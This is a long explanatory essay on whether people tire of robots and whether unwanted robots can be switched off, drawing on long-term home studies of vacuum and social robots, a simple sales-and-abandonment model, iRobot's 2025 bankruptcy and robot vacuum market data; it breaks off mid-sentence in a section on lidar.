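# Whether People Tire of Advanced Robots, and Whether Unwanted Robots Can Be Switched Off

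## The argument from boredom, the reply from the market, and what "switched off" can mean

People have worried about displacement, the loss of human jobs or tasks to machines, for as long as engineers have promised capable robots. In *Robotic Nation FAQ*, written around 2003, Marshall Brain predicted that smart robots would start to arrive around 2030 and take about half of all US jobs over the following decade or two.

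One common doubt about forecasts like this is that people tire of gadgets. A robot that amuses a household in January may sit in a cupboard by June, and a firm whose customers lose interest runs out of money. The same doubters often add that a robot is an electrical appliance, so somebody can unplug it if it becomes a nuisance. Their opponents answer that consumer markets keep producing better machines, and that a machine in wide use is hard to turn off.

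### The argument from boredom

Spelled out, the doubt is a chain of claims:

1. People buy robots largely because robots are new.
2. Newness fades.
3. Once it has faded, sales drop, and the makers lose money and stop.
4. Robots that nobody makes or uses displace nobody.
5. If an unwanted robot is still running somewhere, a person can unplug it.

The whole chain of argument has no standard source. Its parts appear separately, usually in passing. *ok, who unplugged the matrix?* (2008), a post on the blog World of Weird Things, presents the last step as a joke about robotic overlords. Barack Obama made a similar joke, about AI in general rather than robots, in a *Wired* interview that MIT News dates to October 2016. In the extract that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, put online, he recommends keeping "somebody close to the power cord" and yanking it out at the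 right moment.

In *Where Are The Robots We Were Promised?*, the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck (2024) makes a more serious case that robots lose money. He calls robots "solutions looking for problems" and points to Baxter, a robot that Rodney Brooks's company sold for perhaps five years before dropping it as financially unviable. Bartneck argues that most robots do too little that is useful, not that their owners get bored, and he readily grants that robot floor cleaners are useful.

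The investor Kai-Fu Lee's predictions only partly support either side. He expects humanoid service robots to fail because they will disappoint buyers, but he also expects AI to replace a massive number of manual, repetitive and analytical jobs within a decade. Someone can accept that a whole class of robots will fail and still reject step 4's comforting conclusion, because other machines may take the jobs.

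Step 2 has the best evidence. Researchers who study people and robots describe a "novelty effect", in which people are more interested in a product, or use it more, because it is new, and this fades as they get used to it. The effect is common enough that *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) counts an interaction as long-term only if it continues after the novelty effect has faded.

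Children's interest in robots clearly fades in some studies. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) cites work by Salter and colleagues, who found pupils more bored after long exposure to robots in their schools, and by Serholt and colleagues, who found that children responded less and less socially to robot tutors. The earlier studies collected in *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023) are more mixed. Children lost interest in QRIO, a small humanoid, but towards the end of the same study they were hugging it and pulling it by the hand for a walk. Users of another robot reported a worse experience at first and a better one later.

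It is uncertain how far any of this applies to current robots. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), on a robot in a public space, notes that much of the literature on long deployments predates robots that use large language models to converse, and that few studies in public places follow the same people across encounters. It also summarizes the older findings more loosely than step 2 does, saying that engagement "dips or changes".

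Step 1 is weaker because it leaves out buyers who have no feelings about the machine. Economists call their demand "derived demand" because it comes from demand for what the machine helps to produce. A warehouse operator buys robots to move parcels, whether or not anyone still finds the robots interesting after a year.

Boredom can still reduce derived demand. *Long-Term, Store-Front Robotics* (2024) describes a study by Reimann and colleagues in which a robot in a shop attracted people who had not meant to buy wine. The shopkeeper's demand for such a robot is derived, since it depends on selling wine, but the robot contributes to the sale through its novelty. When passers-by stop being curious, the shopkeeper no longer has a reason to have it. It is therefore useful to ask whether a working robot's output depends on people finding it new.

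### Two senses of "boring"

"Boring" can mean that people no longer want a thing, or that it has become so ordinary that nobody remarks on it. The argument from boredom depends on the first meaning, but people in the robot business often write that robots should become boring in the second sense.

The plainest example is a guest post in IEEE Spectrum, *Dear Reader, I Have News for You*, whose full title adds that robots are boring. Robohub's *Turning robots into products* names the author as Erin Rapacki, who was then marketing mobile robots at the industrial robotics company Adept Technology. The site's interview with her, *Turning robots into products with Erin Rapacki* (2011), dates the post to about the end of that year. Rapacki wanted robots "so enmeshed in our lives that people stop paying attention to them". She compared them to aeroplanes, which at first drew crowds to watch stunts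 that produced nothing. Today millions of people fly, passengers care about the fare and the hassle, and the press ignores a successful round trip. Rapacki thought the robots of her day were still at the stunt stage, and that if they succeeded commercially, people would stop gathering to watch them.

Rapacki was, by her own account, promoting a product, a small wheeled platform that other firms could build on. An analogy with aviation also proves nothing about robots, since plenty of stunts never led to an industry. Still, the distinction holds without the analogy. In *Beyond the CES hype*, Jason Corso (2026) makes a similar point about lifts, which terrified their first passengers. Human operators stayed on board to build trust, even after a button could do their work. People now take lifts for granted, but nobody would say that lifts failed because the public got bored of them.

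The two senses of "boring" are easy to confuse. A post on the software company Red Hat's blog remarks that the novelty of interacting with robots wears off quickly, and in the next sentence calls for technology that blends into the background. Both can apply to the same robot, and in both cases people look at it less, talk about it less and stop showing it to visitors. A robot is boring in the sense the doubters need if its owner has stopped running it, and in Rapacki's sense if it runs every day while the owner thinks about something else.

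This matters for interpreting the studies above because several of them measured attention or social response. Falling engagement alone doesn't show whether a pupil who no longer greets a robot tutor has given up on it or is getting on with the lesson.

### The reply from the market

The reply also goes in steps:

1. Buyers prefer the more capable machine.
2. A firm that falls behind its rivals loses its customers, so every firm has to keep improving its product.
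3. Each new generation is new again, and more useful than the last, so demand revives before boredom can kill the industry.
4. Robots therefore spread until people rely on them, and by then switching them off costs too much.

Joseph Schumpeter (1950) argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that economists paid too much attention to price competition among firms selling similar products. In his view, the competition that counts comes from new products and technologies, which threaten the existence of established firms, while price cutting only reduces their profits. The prospect of such competition puts pressure on firms even before a rival appears.

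Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), applied the idea to intelligent machines and supported it with his experience of selling speech recognition software. He reports that each slightly more intelligent version was worth more to customers, and sales rose. His company could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the price of the current one, and couldn't give away versions two generations old. The three main surviving competitors stayed close in quality, while others that fell behind, such as Speech Systems, closed. Kurzweil thought the same was true of every product "from bread makers to cars", and that only the repeal of capitalism would stop it.

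This evidence is one businessman's recollection. The essay also contains another possible explanation for the sales, the falling price. In its table of speech recognition software, the price falls from $5,000 in 1985 to $500 in 1995 and $50 in 2000, while the vocabulary grows from 1,000 words to 100,000. We can't tell from these figures how much of the demand came from the software's intelligence and how much from its price. The story also doesn't include anyone who tired of speech recognition and came back to it, which step 3 of the reply requires.

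Schumpeter's argument has a different gap. It implies that something new will replace the old, but not that the new thing will be a robot. Bartneck gives the example of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, which can walk through a power plant and read a gauge. The plant's owner could instead install a gauge that transmits its own reading. The advanced product would still win, but the robot maker would lose the sale to a sensor. Mind Matters (2019), an opinion site, objects that a laundry-folding robot has to compete for floor space with appliances that people already consider indispensable. Its makers have a chance if a folding unit becomes a customary addition to the washer and dryer, which has little to do with how advanced the machine is.

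### A small model of sales and abandonment

Some arithmetic shows what the two sides are actually disagreeing about. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers.

Call the number of robots in use at a given time the installed base, $N$. Makers sell $S$ robots a year. Each year owners abandon a share $a$ of the robots in use, where abandonment means an owner's lasting end of use of a robot that still works. (Robots also break. The model ignores that, though one could fold breakdowns into $a$.) Then next year's installed base is

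$$N_{t+1} = (1-a)\,N_t + S.$$

It stops changing when the robots going out of use equal the robots coming in, $aN = S$, which gives

$$N = \frac{S}{a}.$$

With $S$ at 1 million, the installed base settles at 2 million if owners abandon 50% a year, and at 10 million if they abandon 10%. It levels off sooner at the higher rate. Starting from nothing, it reaches about 1.9 million after four years of sales if owners abandon 50% a year. If they abandon 10%, it reaches about 6.5 million after ten years and is still growing.

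Boredom raises the abandonment rate $a$, and better models raise sales $S$. Both sides can be right about the effect they describe. Only the ratio of $S$ to $a$ matters, so doubling sales exactly cancels a doubling of the abandonment rate.

But the two numbers aren't independent. Suppose a better model lifts sales from 1 million to 2 million a year in the 10% case, and every extra sale is a replacement purchase by someone who already owned a robot of that kind. If each of those buyers puts away an old robot that still works, abandonment also rises from 1 million to 2 million a year, $a$ becomes 20%, and the installed base of robots in use stays at 10 million.

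That case also shows a gap in step 3 of the boredom argument. A maker that earns its money at the moment of sale depends on $S$. High abandonment ruins the maker only when it runs out of first-time buyers and bored customers don't buy again, or when its income comes from monthly fees, which stop when use stops.

Neither $S$ nor $a$ gives the number of jobs lost, which also depends on how much paid human work each robot in use takes over. Ten million robot pets might displace nobody, while ten thousand machines that each do one person's paid job could displace ten thousand people. A forecast of displacement like Brain's is mostly a claim about how much paid work each robot takes over, which has little to do with whether people get bored of robots at home.

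### What "switched off" can mean

The last step of each argument concerns the off switch, and people often misunderstand one another here because they have different events in mind. An emergency stop is a control that halts a machine at once or after a short controlled stop. In a service shutdown, the maker closes the servers a robot depends on, which disables some or all of its functions. Grounding is an order or decision that takes a whole fleet of robots out of service. Removal means taking a type of system out of use for good, whether or not anything replaces it.

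| | Who holds the switch | How fast it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Whoever can reach the button or has the remote control | Seconds or less | The interrupted task, and any harm from stopping in mid-movement |
| Service shutdown | The maker, or whoever controls its servers | At once when the servers close, after whatever notice the maker gives | Owners lose functions they paid for |
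| Grounding | The fleet's operator, or a regulator with power over it | Hours or days once somebody decides | Lost income for the operator, lost service for customers |
| Removal | The owners, sometimes under a government's order | Months or years | The replacement, the labour of fitting it, and any work left undone meanwhile |

Obama's power cord belongs in the top row. His plan has one person standing next to one machine, and it works only if that person recognises the one moment to act. Just before Obama's joke, Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had given a reason to think someone might. He said that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, so people could watch for them. A household robot is even easier to switch off, since its owner can take out the battery without hurrying.

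The claim that "any unwanted robot can be unplugged" doesn't specify whose wishes count. An owner who is bored with a robot can switch it off and lose little. A warehouse worker whose job has gone to a robot may badly want it gone but has no right to unplug it, because the employer owns it and is content with it. In a service shutdown, the owner may still love the robot, but the maker turns it off anyway.

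The four kinds of switching off differ even more in cost than in control. Pressing a stop button on one robot costs about the same however many others exist, but the cost of grounding or removal grows with the number of robots installed and with how much other activity depends on them. For this reason, some writers hold that dependence eventually makes switching off impossible. A robot that has become boring in Rapacki's sense would be especially hard to switch off, because its users have stopped noticing it and may not have kept any other way of doing the work.

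## What happens to robots left in homes for months

If people use robots mainly because robots are new, a household given one should have stopped using it after half a year. Several research groups have tested this by giving robots to households and returning at intervals to ask who was still using them and why. The novelty effect is strongest in the first weeks, so a short study mostly measures excitement.

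Interest faded in these studies, usually within about two months, but people didn't always stop using their robots. Some kept running a robot after they had stopped noticing it, while others stopped running one even though they had grown fond of it.

### Thirty Roombas in Atlanta

For *Robots in the Wild* (2009), Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave Roombas, iRobot's disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaners, to 30 households in and around Atlanta between June 2007 and August 2008. None of the households had owned a robotic appliance before. iRobot donated the robots, and the households kept them afterwards. The researchers visited each home a week before the robot arrived, on the day it arrived, and then two weeks, two months and six months later. One household dropped out before the last visit, so there were 149 visits in total.

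In a second paper on the same homes, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010), in *Domestic Robot Ecology*, divided the experience into four stages:

1. **Pre-adoption.** People form expectations. Asked to mark on a floor plan where the robot would run, every household marked the whole indoor area.
2. **Adoption.** People meet the robot and get a first impression.
3. **Adaptation.** For about a month people experiment with the robot and rearrange the home around it. At this stage they decide whether to carry on.
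4. **Use and retention.** Those who carry on settle into a routine.

The researchers took these stages from earlier theories of how people adopt technology and sorted their interviews into them. The scheme therefore organises the findings, and the study doesn't prove that everyone passes through four stages.

The novelty effect shows up within minutes. The adults rated the Roomba on seven-point scales before and after first running it for about 15 minutes. Their average rating rose from 4.27 to 4.75 for entertainment and from 3.92 to 4.42 for emotional attachment. Their rating for usefulness in cleaning also rose, from 4.93 to 5.19, but that change was small enough to be chance.

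During the adaptation stage, households ran the robot more often than their floors needed. Thirteen named it within two weeks, and 18 demonstrated it to visitors or relatives. Three bought it a costume. One household took it on holiday and ran it on a pool table to watch it hit the ball. People also did work to help it, such as cutting the tassels off a rug that kept tangling it.

Most of the play had stopped by the end of the study. At two weeks most households ticked "watch it for fun" on a checklist of activities, and at six months hardly any did. Children who had been excited to switch the robot on at two weeks had stopped doing so by two months. The number of households that talked to the robot fell from 19 to 12.

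Many households kept using the Roomba, though less ambitiously than they had planned. One family had marked all three floors of its house but ended up cleaning only the busiest rooms with it, such as the living room and kitchen. In another household, the robot was still cleaning the floors but had become boring in Rapacki's sense. A participant there told the researchers that she no longer kept track of how she used it, just as she didn't think about how she used her refrigerator or microwave.

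People may neglect a robot that seems ordinary. Some disliked having a vacuum cleaner on show, so they put it behind a sofa or in an unused room and then forgot about it. Households that solved this problem kept it somewhere discreet but visible on the way out of the door.

The two papers describe several households that stopped, or nearly stopped:

- One man had said beforehand that he wouldn't use a robot if he had to clear the floor for it. He had to clear the floor for it, and he gave up after a few trials.
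- In another home, two girls aged 9 and 12 took over running and maintaining the Roomba. At two weeks the household ticked 10 of the 11 activities on the checklist. At six months it ticked none, not even cleaning.
- A third participant renamed her robot from Andreas to Ricky the day after it came and emailed the researchers to let them know. She liked how well it cleaned. It kept breaking down, she accused the researchers of having programmed it to fail, and after five months she stopped using it.

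Only the second of these looks like the boredom the doubters describe, but the papers don't give that family's reason. Another household hardly touched its Roomba for four months, then began using it regularly in the fifth, after taking it to a cottage. A researcher who stopped visiting after three months would have wrongly concluded that the household had abandoned the robot.

Sung and colleagues don't report how many of the 30 households stopped using their robot altogether. Counting would have been difficult anyway, because people felt guilty about not using it, and some said they had used it but couldn't describe what they had done. The researchers checked whether people had used the robot by asking when it made sounds. Most regular users knew the start, stop and low-battery sounds, while others didn't know that it made any.

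### Nine households near Lausanne

Fink, Bauwens and colleagues ran a similar study in Switzerland from March to October 2011 and did publish a count, in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (2013). They gave newer Roombas to nine households (30 people) and recruited only people who were interested in having one. They made the same five visits and asked the households to keep cleaning diaries.

After six months, three households had made the robot part of their routine and said they couldn't imagine living without it. Four used it occasionally and said they wouldn't buy one, though all four wanted to keep the one they had. The remaining two had stopped using it.

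So two of the nine, or possibly three, abandoned the robot. Fink and colleagues count a 71-year-old woman as an occasional user, but they also write that she stopped using the robot completely after about three months. Another occasional user moved abroad after five months and missed the final visit.

The 71-year-old was also the person most attached to her Roomba. She talked to it, and she cleared away stacks of newspapers that had stood in her living room for more than two years because she felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them. Before a holiday she phoned the researchers to ask whether a neighbour should have it, in case it lacked attention. But she was afraid it would mark her Persian carpets, so she ran it only in the kitchen and got little practical use out of it.

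One 40-year-old man who lived alone used to vacuum about once a month, when his phone reminded him. Once he had a Roomba, he ran it daily. In the first days he often came home to find it stuck, and each time he removed whatever had caused the problem. For six months he put the coffee table on the sofa and moved the chairs so that the robot could get around. He valued no longer having to vacuum by hand, and he also enjoyed his colleagues' interest in the robot.

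One of the families that stopped using the robot already vacuumed every day. Their flat had door sills that the robot couldn't cross, and the noise woke the parents when they tried running it at night. In other homes, the problem was how people used the robot. Many expected a faster and better version of their ordinary vacuum cleaner, but the robot worked best when left alone for a long time. A third of the recorded runs lasted 15 minutes or less, because people tended to switch it off before it had finished.

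The ratings are awkward for the argument from boredom. Fifteen people rated the robot at five points, from before they first saw it to the end of the six months, on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Before seeing it | After first use | Two weeks | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Usefulness | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Impact on the household | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

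Ratings for fun barely changed, while ratings for usefulness and impact fell. If boredom had driven people away, the ratings for fun should have fallen. Households that adopted the robot also rated it more useful, at 6.1 on average, compared with 4.6 for occasional users and 3.9 for those who stopped using it. The three groups' ratings for fun didn't differ reliably.

These ratings are limited evidence because they came from only fifteen people, and family members filled in the scales in front of one another. People who had put the robot away may also have called it useless because they had stopped using it, rather than having stopped because it was useless. But the ratings people gave before seeing the robot suggest that many were later disappointed rather than bored. Those who went on to adopt it had given it the lowest overall rating, 4.5, and those who went on to reject it had given it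 the highest, 5.7.

### Seventy social robots and the mere-exposure effect

A vacuum robot is still useful for cleaning floors after the novelty wears off. Social robots are a harder test because their main purpose is to interact with people, though the evidence on how much people like them looks better at first sight.

*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) reports on 70 robots placed in homes for up to six months, with questionnaires and interviews at six points. Users' evaluations dropped at first and later rose. The paper compares this with the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like a thing more as it becomes familiar, even if it doesn't improve or benefit its owner. If this explains the rise, a robot that people keep through a dull second month might become welcome just because they have grown used to it.

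The mere-exposure effect and the novelty effect can act on the same person in opposite directions. Excitement about a robot may fade within weeks while familiarity builds over months, which would produce a dip in liking followed by a recovery.

Average ratings can fall and then rise even if nobody comes to like the robot more, because people who dislike it may leave the study. In an invented example, 21 people all start by rating a robot 5 out of 7. After a month, 14 of them rate it 3 and the other seven still rate it 5, so the average is about 3.7. By six months the 14 have left the study and only the seven answer, so the average is 5 again.

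Most of the participants interviewed for the project had left by six months. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) describes the robot, Karotz, as an internet-connected rabbit 30 centimetres high with movable ears and a light in its belly. It read out the news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and made occasional random remarks. The researchers interviewed 21 participants before it arrived and again on the day it came, 18 after two weeks, 17 after a month, 13 after two months and seven after six months.

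De Graaf and colleagues write that by the two-month interviews, the people who had rejected the robot had left the study, and those who remained were more positive about its benefits. At least the interview part of the project therefore followed the same pattern as the invented example.

Dropouts may not explain the whole rise. The 2016 paper cites a statistical method for longitudinal studies with missing answers, so the researchers knew of the problem and may have allowed for it in the questionnaire results. The best check would be to look only at people who answered every time, or to keep questioning those who had stopped using the robot. Fink and colleagues kept visiting households that had given up on their vacuum robots, and found that average ratings for usefulness, impact and overall impression were lowest at six months, with no recovery. This is weak evidence against a general mere-exposure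 effect for home robots, because the study used a different robot and had only 15 participants.

Another possible reason for the rise is that the robots had changed by the end. Owners had picked their favourite functions, removed applications that didn't suit them and learned how to keep the rabbit quiet at night. They may have liked the robot more because it was better adjusted to them, rather than because they had grown used to it.

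Even if the mere-exposure effect applies to home robots, it can only help a robot that people still see and hear. Someone who unplugs a robot in the third week and puts it in a drawer gets no further exposure to it.

In the Karotz interviews, a 22-year-old woman in student housing who was still in the study at six months said the robot was more like a toy and that "at a certain point it becomes boring". She had seen and used most of the programs. But among the seven people who stayed in the study, most of those who still saw benefits valued the robot's company more than its practical functions.

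This seems to conflict with the project's other finding. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, collected people's reasons for refusing or abandoning the 70 robots. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over in the short term, and needs a relevant function to keep them in the longer term. Both findings could hold if people who wanted a function found that their phones already had it and dropped out, so that the last interviews mostly reached people who liked having the rabbit around. Participants did often compare Karotz with a phone or tablet in the interviews.

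### Children, toys and a robot kitten

The strongest evidence for boredom comes from children. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) followed 321 children aged eight and nine who had a Cozmo, a small toy robot with an expressive face, at home for eight weeks. Data were collected six times, through the children's own reports and observation. Their acceptance of the robot fell over the eight weeks, most steeply after two to four weeks.

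The children rarely refused the robot at first. They used it and then stopped, or alternated between using it and not. The strongest reasons for not using it were competition from other toys and a lack of motivation to play with it. This pattern is close to what the doubters have in mind, and with 321 participants it is much harder to dismiss as a result of who happened to take part.

It also shows that "stopped" can include children who have only paused. A child may ignore Cozmo in week five and play with it again in week seven, and eight weeks is too short to tell who will return. Toys may also be a special case, because a toy's only purpose is to amuse, and a child who is no longer amused has no other reason to switch it on.

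Adults with pet robots describe a milder loss of interest. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, a study of socially isolated college students who lived with a robot kitten, reports that the students played with it regularly at first and then less and less.

One student was reluctant to call the robot kitten boring, and said "it just kind of blended into the rest of my life again". That could describe a robot that still gets some attention or one that sits on a shelf, and the difference matters for the installed base.

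### Does a useful task keep a robot in use?

The obvious comparison sets the vacuum robots against the social ones:

| Study | Robot | Participants and length | Who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sung and colleagues | Roomba | 30 households, six months | Individual cases, no total |
| Fink and colleagues | Roomba | Nine households, six months | Two households, or three with the 71-year-old |
| de Graaf and colleagues | Karotz | 21 people interviewed, six months | 14 people missing from the last interview |
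| *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* | Cozmo | 321 children, eight weeks | Acceptance fell, most steeply after two to four weeks |

The Lausanne figure of two or three out of nine is much lower than the Karotz figure of 14 out of 21, but they measure different things. Researchers in Lausanne kept visiting households that had stopped using their Roomba, and counted them as rejecters. A person missing from the last Karotz interview may have abandoned the robot, or may have grown tired of being interviewed.

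The better comparison is within the Lausanne study, where everyone had much the same robot with the same job. The robot stayed in use only in homes where it did the job well enough to be worth the trouble of clearing the floor and emptying the bin. So a useful task does seem to keep a robot in use once interest fades, as long as the robot performs it well enough in that particular home. An earlier study by Jodi Forlizzi, which Sung and colleagues cite, suggests the same. She gave households either a Roomba or a light upright vacuum cleaner. A year later, the households with the Roomba were still using it, while those with the upright had replaced it with another vacuum cleaner.

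We can put the Lausanne count into the earlier model of sales and abandonment, $N = S/a$. If two of nine households stop in six months and the rest go on stopping at the same pace, the share still using the robot after a year is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.60,$$

which makes $a$ about 40%. With three of nine it is about 56%. At sales of 1 million a year, the installed base would settle at roughly 2.5 million or 1.8 million robots.

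These numbers are unreliable. For two out of nine, a standard 95% confidence interval on the six-month share runs from about 3% to 60%. The assumption of a steady pace is probably wrong too. Fink and colleagues saw few changes in the last four months of their study, and Sung and colleagues saw little change in usage between the second month and the sixth. People seem to give up early if the robot doesn't work for them, and otherwise settle into a routine.

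This changes the arithmetic a good deal. Suppose a third of buyers give up within months and the remaining owners abandon their robots at only 10% a year (an invented figure, since no study here followed owners for long enough to measure it). Then about 667,000 lasting users join each year, and their number settles at

$$\frac{667{,}000}{0.10} \approx 6.7 \text{ million}.$$

Early abandonment is like a cut in sales. The loss is much smaller than if people kept abandoning robots at the same rate every year. The argument from boredom depends on people continuing to tire of their robots after the first few months, and the home studies found little sign of that for vacuum cleaners.

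### Free robots, frequent visitors and older machines

All of this evidence comes from people who didn't choose and pay for their robot in the ordinary way. Free robots go to homes that would never have bought one, which should increase abandonment. But people who expect a researcher to visit may use a robot more than they otherwise would. When Sung and colleagues asked about this at the end of their study, nobody reported feeling obliged to use the Roomba, but some participants showed guilt, which makes those answers hard to trust completely.

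The samples were also unusual. In Atlanta, 46 of the 48 adults had a college or graduate degree, and about half the households earned more than $100,000 a year. Fink and colleagues warn that their nine interested households don't represent the public.

The machines were old, which probably matters most for the vacuum robots. The Roombas of 2007 couldn't map a home, and they got stuck on cables and rugs. Sung and colleagues expected later robots to map the house and avoid obstacles, which would remove several of the reasons people had for giving up. These improvements wouldn't address the objection of the participant in Lausanne who believed no one else, whether husband, cleaning service or robot, could clean as properly as she did.

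For social robots, the bigger change is in conversation. Karotz had a fixed set of programs, and the student who got bored had tried most of them. A robot that uses a large language model can keep producing new remarks, so people should take longer to exhaust what it offers. But they may not keep it for longer. The children with Cozmo stopped using it partly because they had other toys, and a more talkative robot would have to compete with those too.

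Long home studies of such robots are scarce, and the longer studies mostly concern earlier systems. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five older people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Its final assessments took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The series shows that a conversational robot can stay in a home for a year and a half. It also suggests that a newer machine isn't automatically a better companion. When the researchers swapped one person's robot for an identical-looking commercial unit, its count of days since first activation restarted, and the break in continuity confused the person.

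A robot's staying in the home is weak evidence that the family still uses it. Families may keep a robot out of sentiment after they stop using it, as *The robot that stayed* describes.

These studies measured what people did with a robot they already had, so they provide much less evidence about sales. Three of the Atlanta participants bought another Roomba as a present for relatives during the study, and the four occasional users near Lausanne said they wouldn't buy one. None of the households had to decide whether to buy a replacement when the free robot wore out.

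## Roomba and the robot vacuum market

People who buy their own robot vacuum have to decide whether to replace it, and more than twenty years of sales provide a record for checking both arguments. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, even though makers worldwide shipped about 17% more robot vacuums that year than the year before.

### iRobot from 2002 to 2026

Three roboticists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded iRobot in 1990. The company first built machines for defence and space, then released the Roomba in 2002. *Declaration of Karian Wong in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Wong, 2025), a sworn statement by the company's chief financial officer, reports sales of over 2 million in the first two years and more than 50 million by the end of 2025. *Compelling ROI* (Trainer, 2012), a set of company slides, reports more than 6 million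 home robots sold by March 2012. Most sales therefore came after the Roomba's first ten years, which rules out a short fad. They could still reflect the novelty effect, since a Roomba is new to each first-time buyer.

iRobot's peak market share is hard to pin down. Song, in *iRobot files for Chapter 11 as Chinese contract manufacturer takes control*, puts it above 80% worldwide but gives no source. The company's own slides, iRobot's *Investor Day* (2021), claim 62% of the 2020 market outside China for vacuums costing more than $200, and 75% in North America. They also concede that both shares had slipped. Revenue peaked a year later:

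| Year | Revenue | Adjusted gross margin | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1,430m | 44.5% | $146m profit |
| 2021 | $1,565m | 35.3% | $1m loss |
| 2022 | $1,183m | 29.4% | $240m loss |
| 2023 | $891m | 22.5% | $264m loss |
| 2024 | $682m | 25–26% (forecast) | $75–84m loss (forecast) |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods. The figures for 2021 to 2023 and the forecasts come from iRobot's *Raymond James Conference Presentation* (2024), and the 2024 revenue comes from Wong. In December 2021, iRobot told investors to expect revenue of $2.4 to $2.6 billion in 2024.

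Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion in August 2022. The European Commission opened an investigation into the deal in July 2023. That month, iRobot borrowed $200 million to keep operating during the review, and Amazon cut its offer to $1.4 billion. The companies dropped the deal in January 2024 because they saw no way to get the regulators' approval. Amazon paid iRobot $94 million when the deal ended, according to Financier Worldwide's *iRobot files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy*.

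Another possible buyer withdrew in October 2025. iRobot then stopped making scheduled payments to Picea, the Shenzhen company that built most of its robots, and Picea responded by offering to take over iRobot. In November, Picea bought iRobot's secured loans from the original lenders. On 14 December, iRobot filed under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep trading while it reorganises its debts. Picea gave up about $190 million in loans and $74 million in other claims in return for all of iRobot's shares.

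Picea's takeover of iRobot closed on 23 January 2026. iRobot (2026) announced that it would keep its Massachusetts headquarters and set up a separate US subsidiary to protect American customers' data. The first range under Picea had nine models priced from €249 to €899, and Lautier, in *iRobot dévoile 9 nouveaux Roomba, premier lancement depuis le rachat*, judged that it offered roughly what Chinese rivals had been promoting for three years. In July iRobot (2026) brought five new Roombas to North America, along with its first non-robotic floor cleaner. In September it introduced a new flagship (Wilmot, 2026, *iRobot's most advanced Roomba yet uses a clever trick to deep-clean carpets*) and a large robot paired with a tiny one for awkward spaces (Wilmot, 2026, *iRobot’s new 2-in-1 Roomba pairs a bigger robot with a tiny robot*).

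### The market kept growing

*Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, puts 2025 shipments of home cleaning robots at 32.72 million, up 20.1%. The category includes robots for lawns, windows and pools, but vacuums made up nearly three-quarters of the total, or about 24 million. Vacuum shipments grew 17.1%, according to BriefGlance's *Roborock Tops Global Smart Cleaning Robot Market with 17.7% Share*, a summary of a company release. Shipments of lawn mowers (up 63.8%) and window cleaners (up 70.4%) grew much faster, but 17% is strong growth for a product that had been on sale for 23 years.

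iRobot had little part in this growth. TechNode's *Global robotic vacuum shipments reach 5.1 million in Q1* (2025) reports IDC's shares for early 2025: the Chinese company Roborock led with 19.3%, three other Chinese firms followed, and iRobot came fifth with 9.3%. Over the first three quarters its share was 7.9%, Song reports, and it dropped out of the top five. IDC counts units at every price and includes China, so the fall from 62% to 7.9% looks steeper than it was. At home iRobot was still strong, with about 42% of the US market in fiscal 2024 by Wong's figures. But by late 2025 Roborock was citing IDC data that put Roborock first in the US too.

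The figures for 2026 are partial. China Appliance, a magazine run by the Chinese industry association, reports that China exported 5.39 million robot vacuums in the first quarter, worth $1.11 billion. China's customs service introduced a separate category for cleaning robots only this year, so there is no matching figure for 2025. The magazine also quotes Wen Jianping, who runs the research firm AVI DATA and estimates worldwide shipments of about 28 million in 2026. That would be about 17% above the roughly 24 million vacuums in IDC's count for 2025, if the two counts cover the same machines. Dreame, another Chinese maker, says IDC ranked it first in sales and revenue in the first quarter, which would mean it has overtaken Roborock.

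### From bouncing to mapping

The early Roombas had no map. They drove until they hit something, turned and drove off in another direction, with some spiralling and wall-following mixed in. Some arithmetic shows what this costs. Suppose the robot's path is equally likely to cross any part of the floor, and let $k$ be the total area it sweeps divided by the area of the room. The share of the floor it has cleaned at least once is then

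$$1 - e^{-k}.$$

A robot that drives at random has cleaned only 63% of the floor when it has swept an area equal to the whole room ($k=1$), because it keeps crossing its own tracks. It reaches 86% at $k=2$ and 95% at $k=3$. A robot driving in parallel rows gets close to 100% at $k=1$, so random driving needs about three times the distance for a slightly worse result. Furniture reduces coverage further in real rooms.

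To drive in rows, a robot has to keep track of where it is. It usually does this with simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), building a map while working out its own position on the map. Counting wheel turns isn't enough, because wheels slip on rugs and the errors add up.

iRobot did this with a camera, starting with the Roomba 980 in 2015. Software picks out distinctive points in the picture, such as the corner of a door frame, and follows them from one image to the next. As the robot moves, near points shift across the picture more than distant ones, and from these shifts the software estimates both where the points are and how far the robot has travelled. The method needs light and something to look at. A dark hallway or a blank white wall gives it very little.

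Lidar measures distances directly. A small spinning turret on top of the robot sends out a laser beam and picks up the reflection. Some sensors time the round trip. With $c$ the speed of light and $t$ the time taken, the distance is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

so a wall three metres away returns the light after 20 billionths of a second. Cheaper sensors often use triangulation instead: the detector sits a few centimetres to one side of the laser, and the nearer the wall, the further the reflected spot shifts across the detector.

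Either way, each reading consists of a distance $d$ and a direction $\theta$. If the robot is at $(x, y)$, the beam has hit something at

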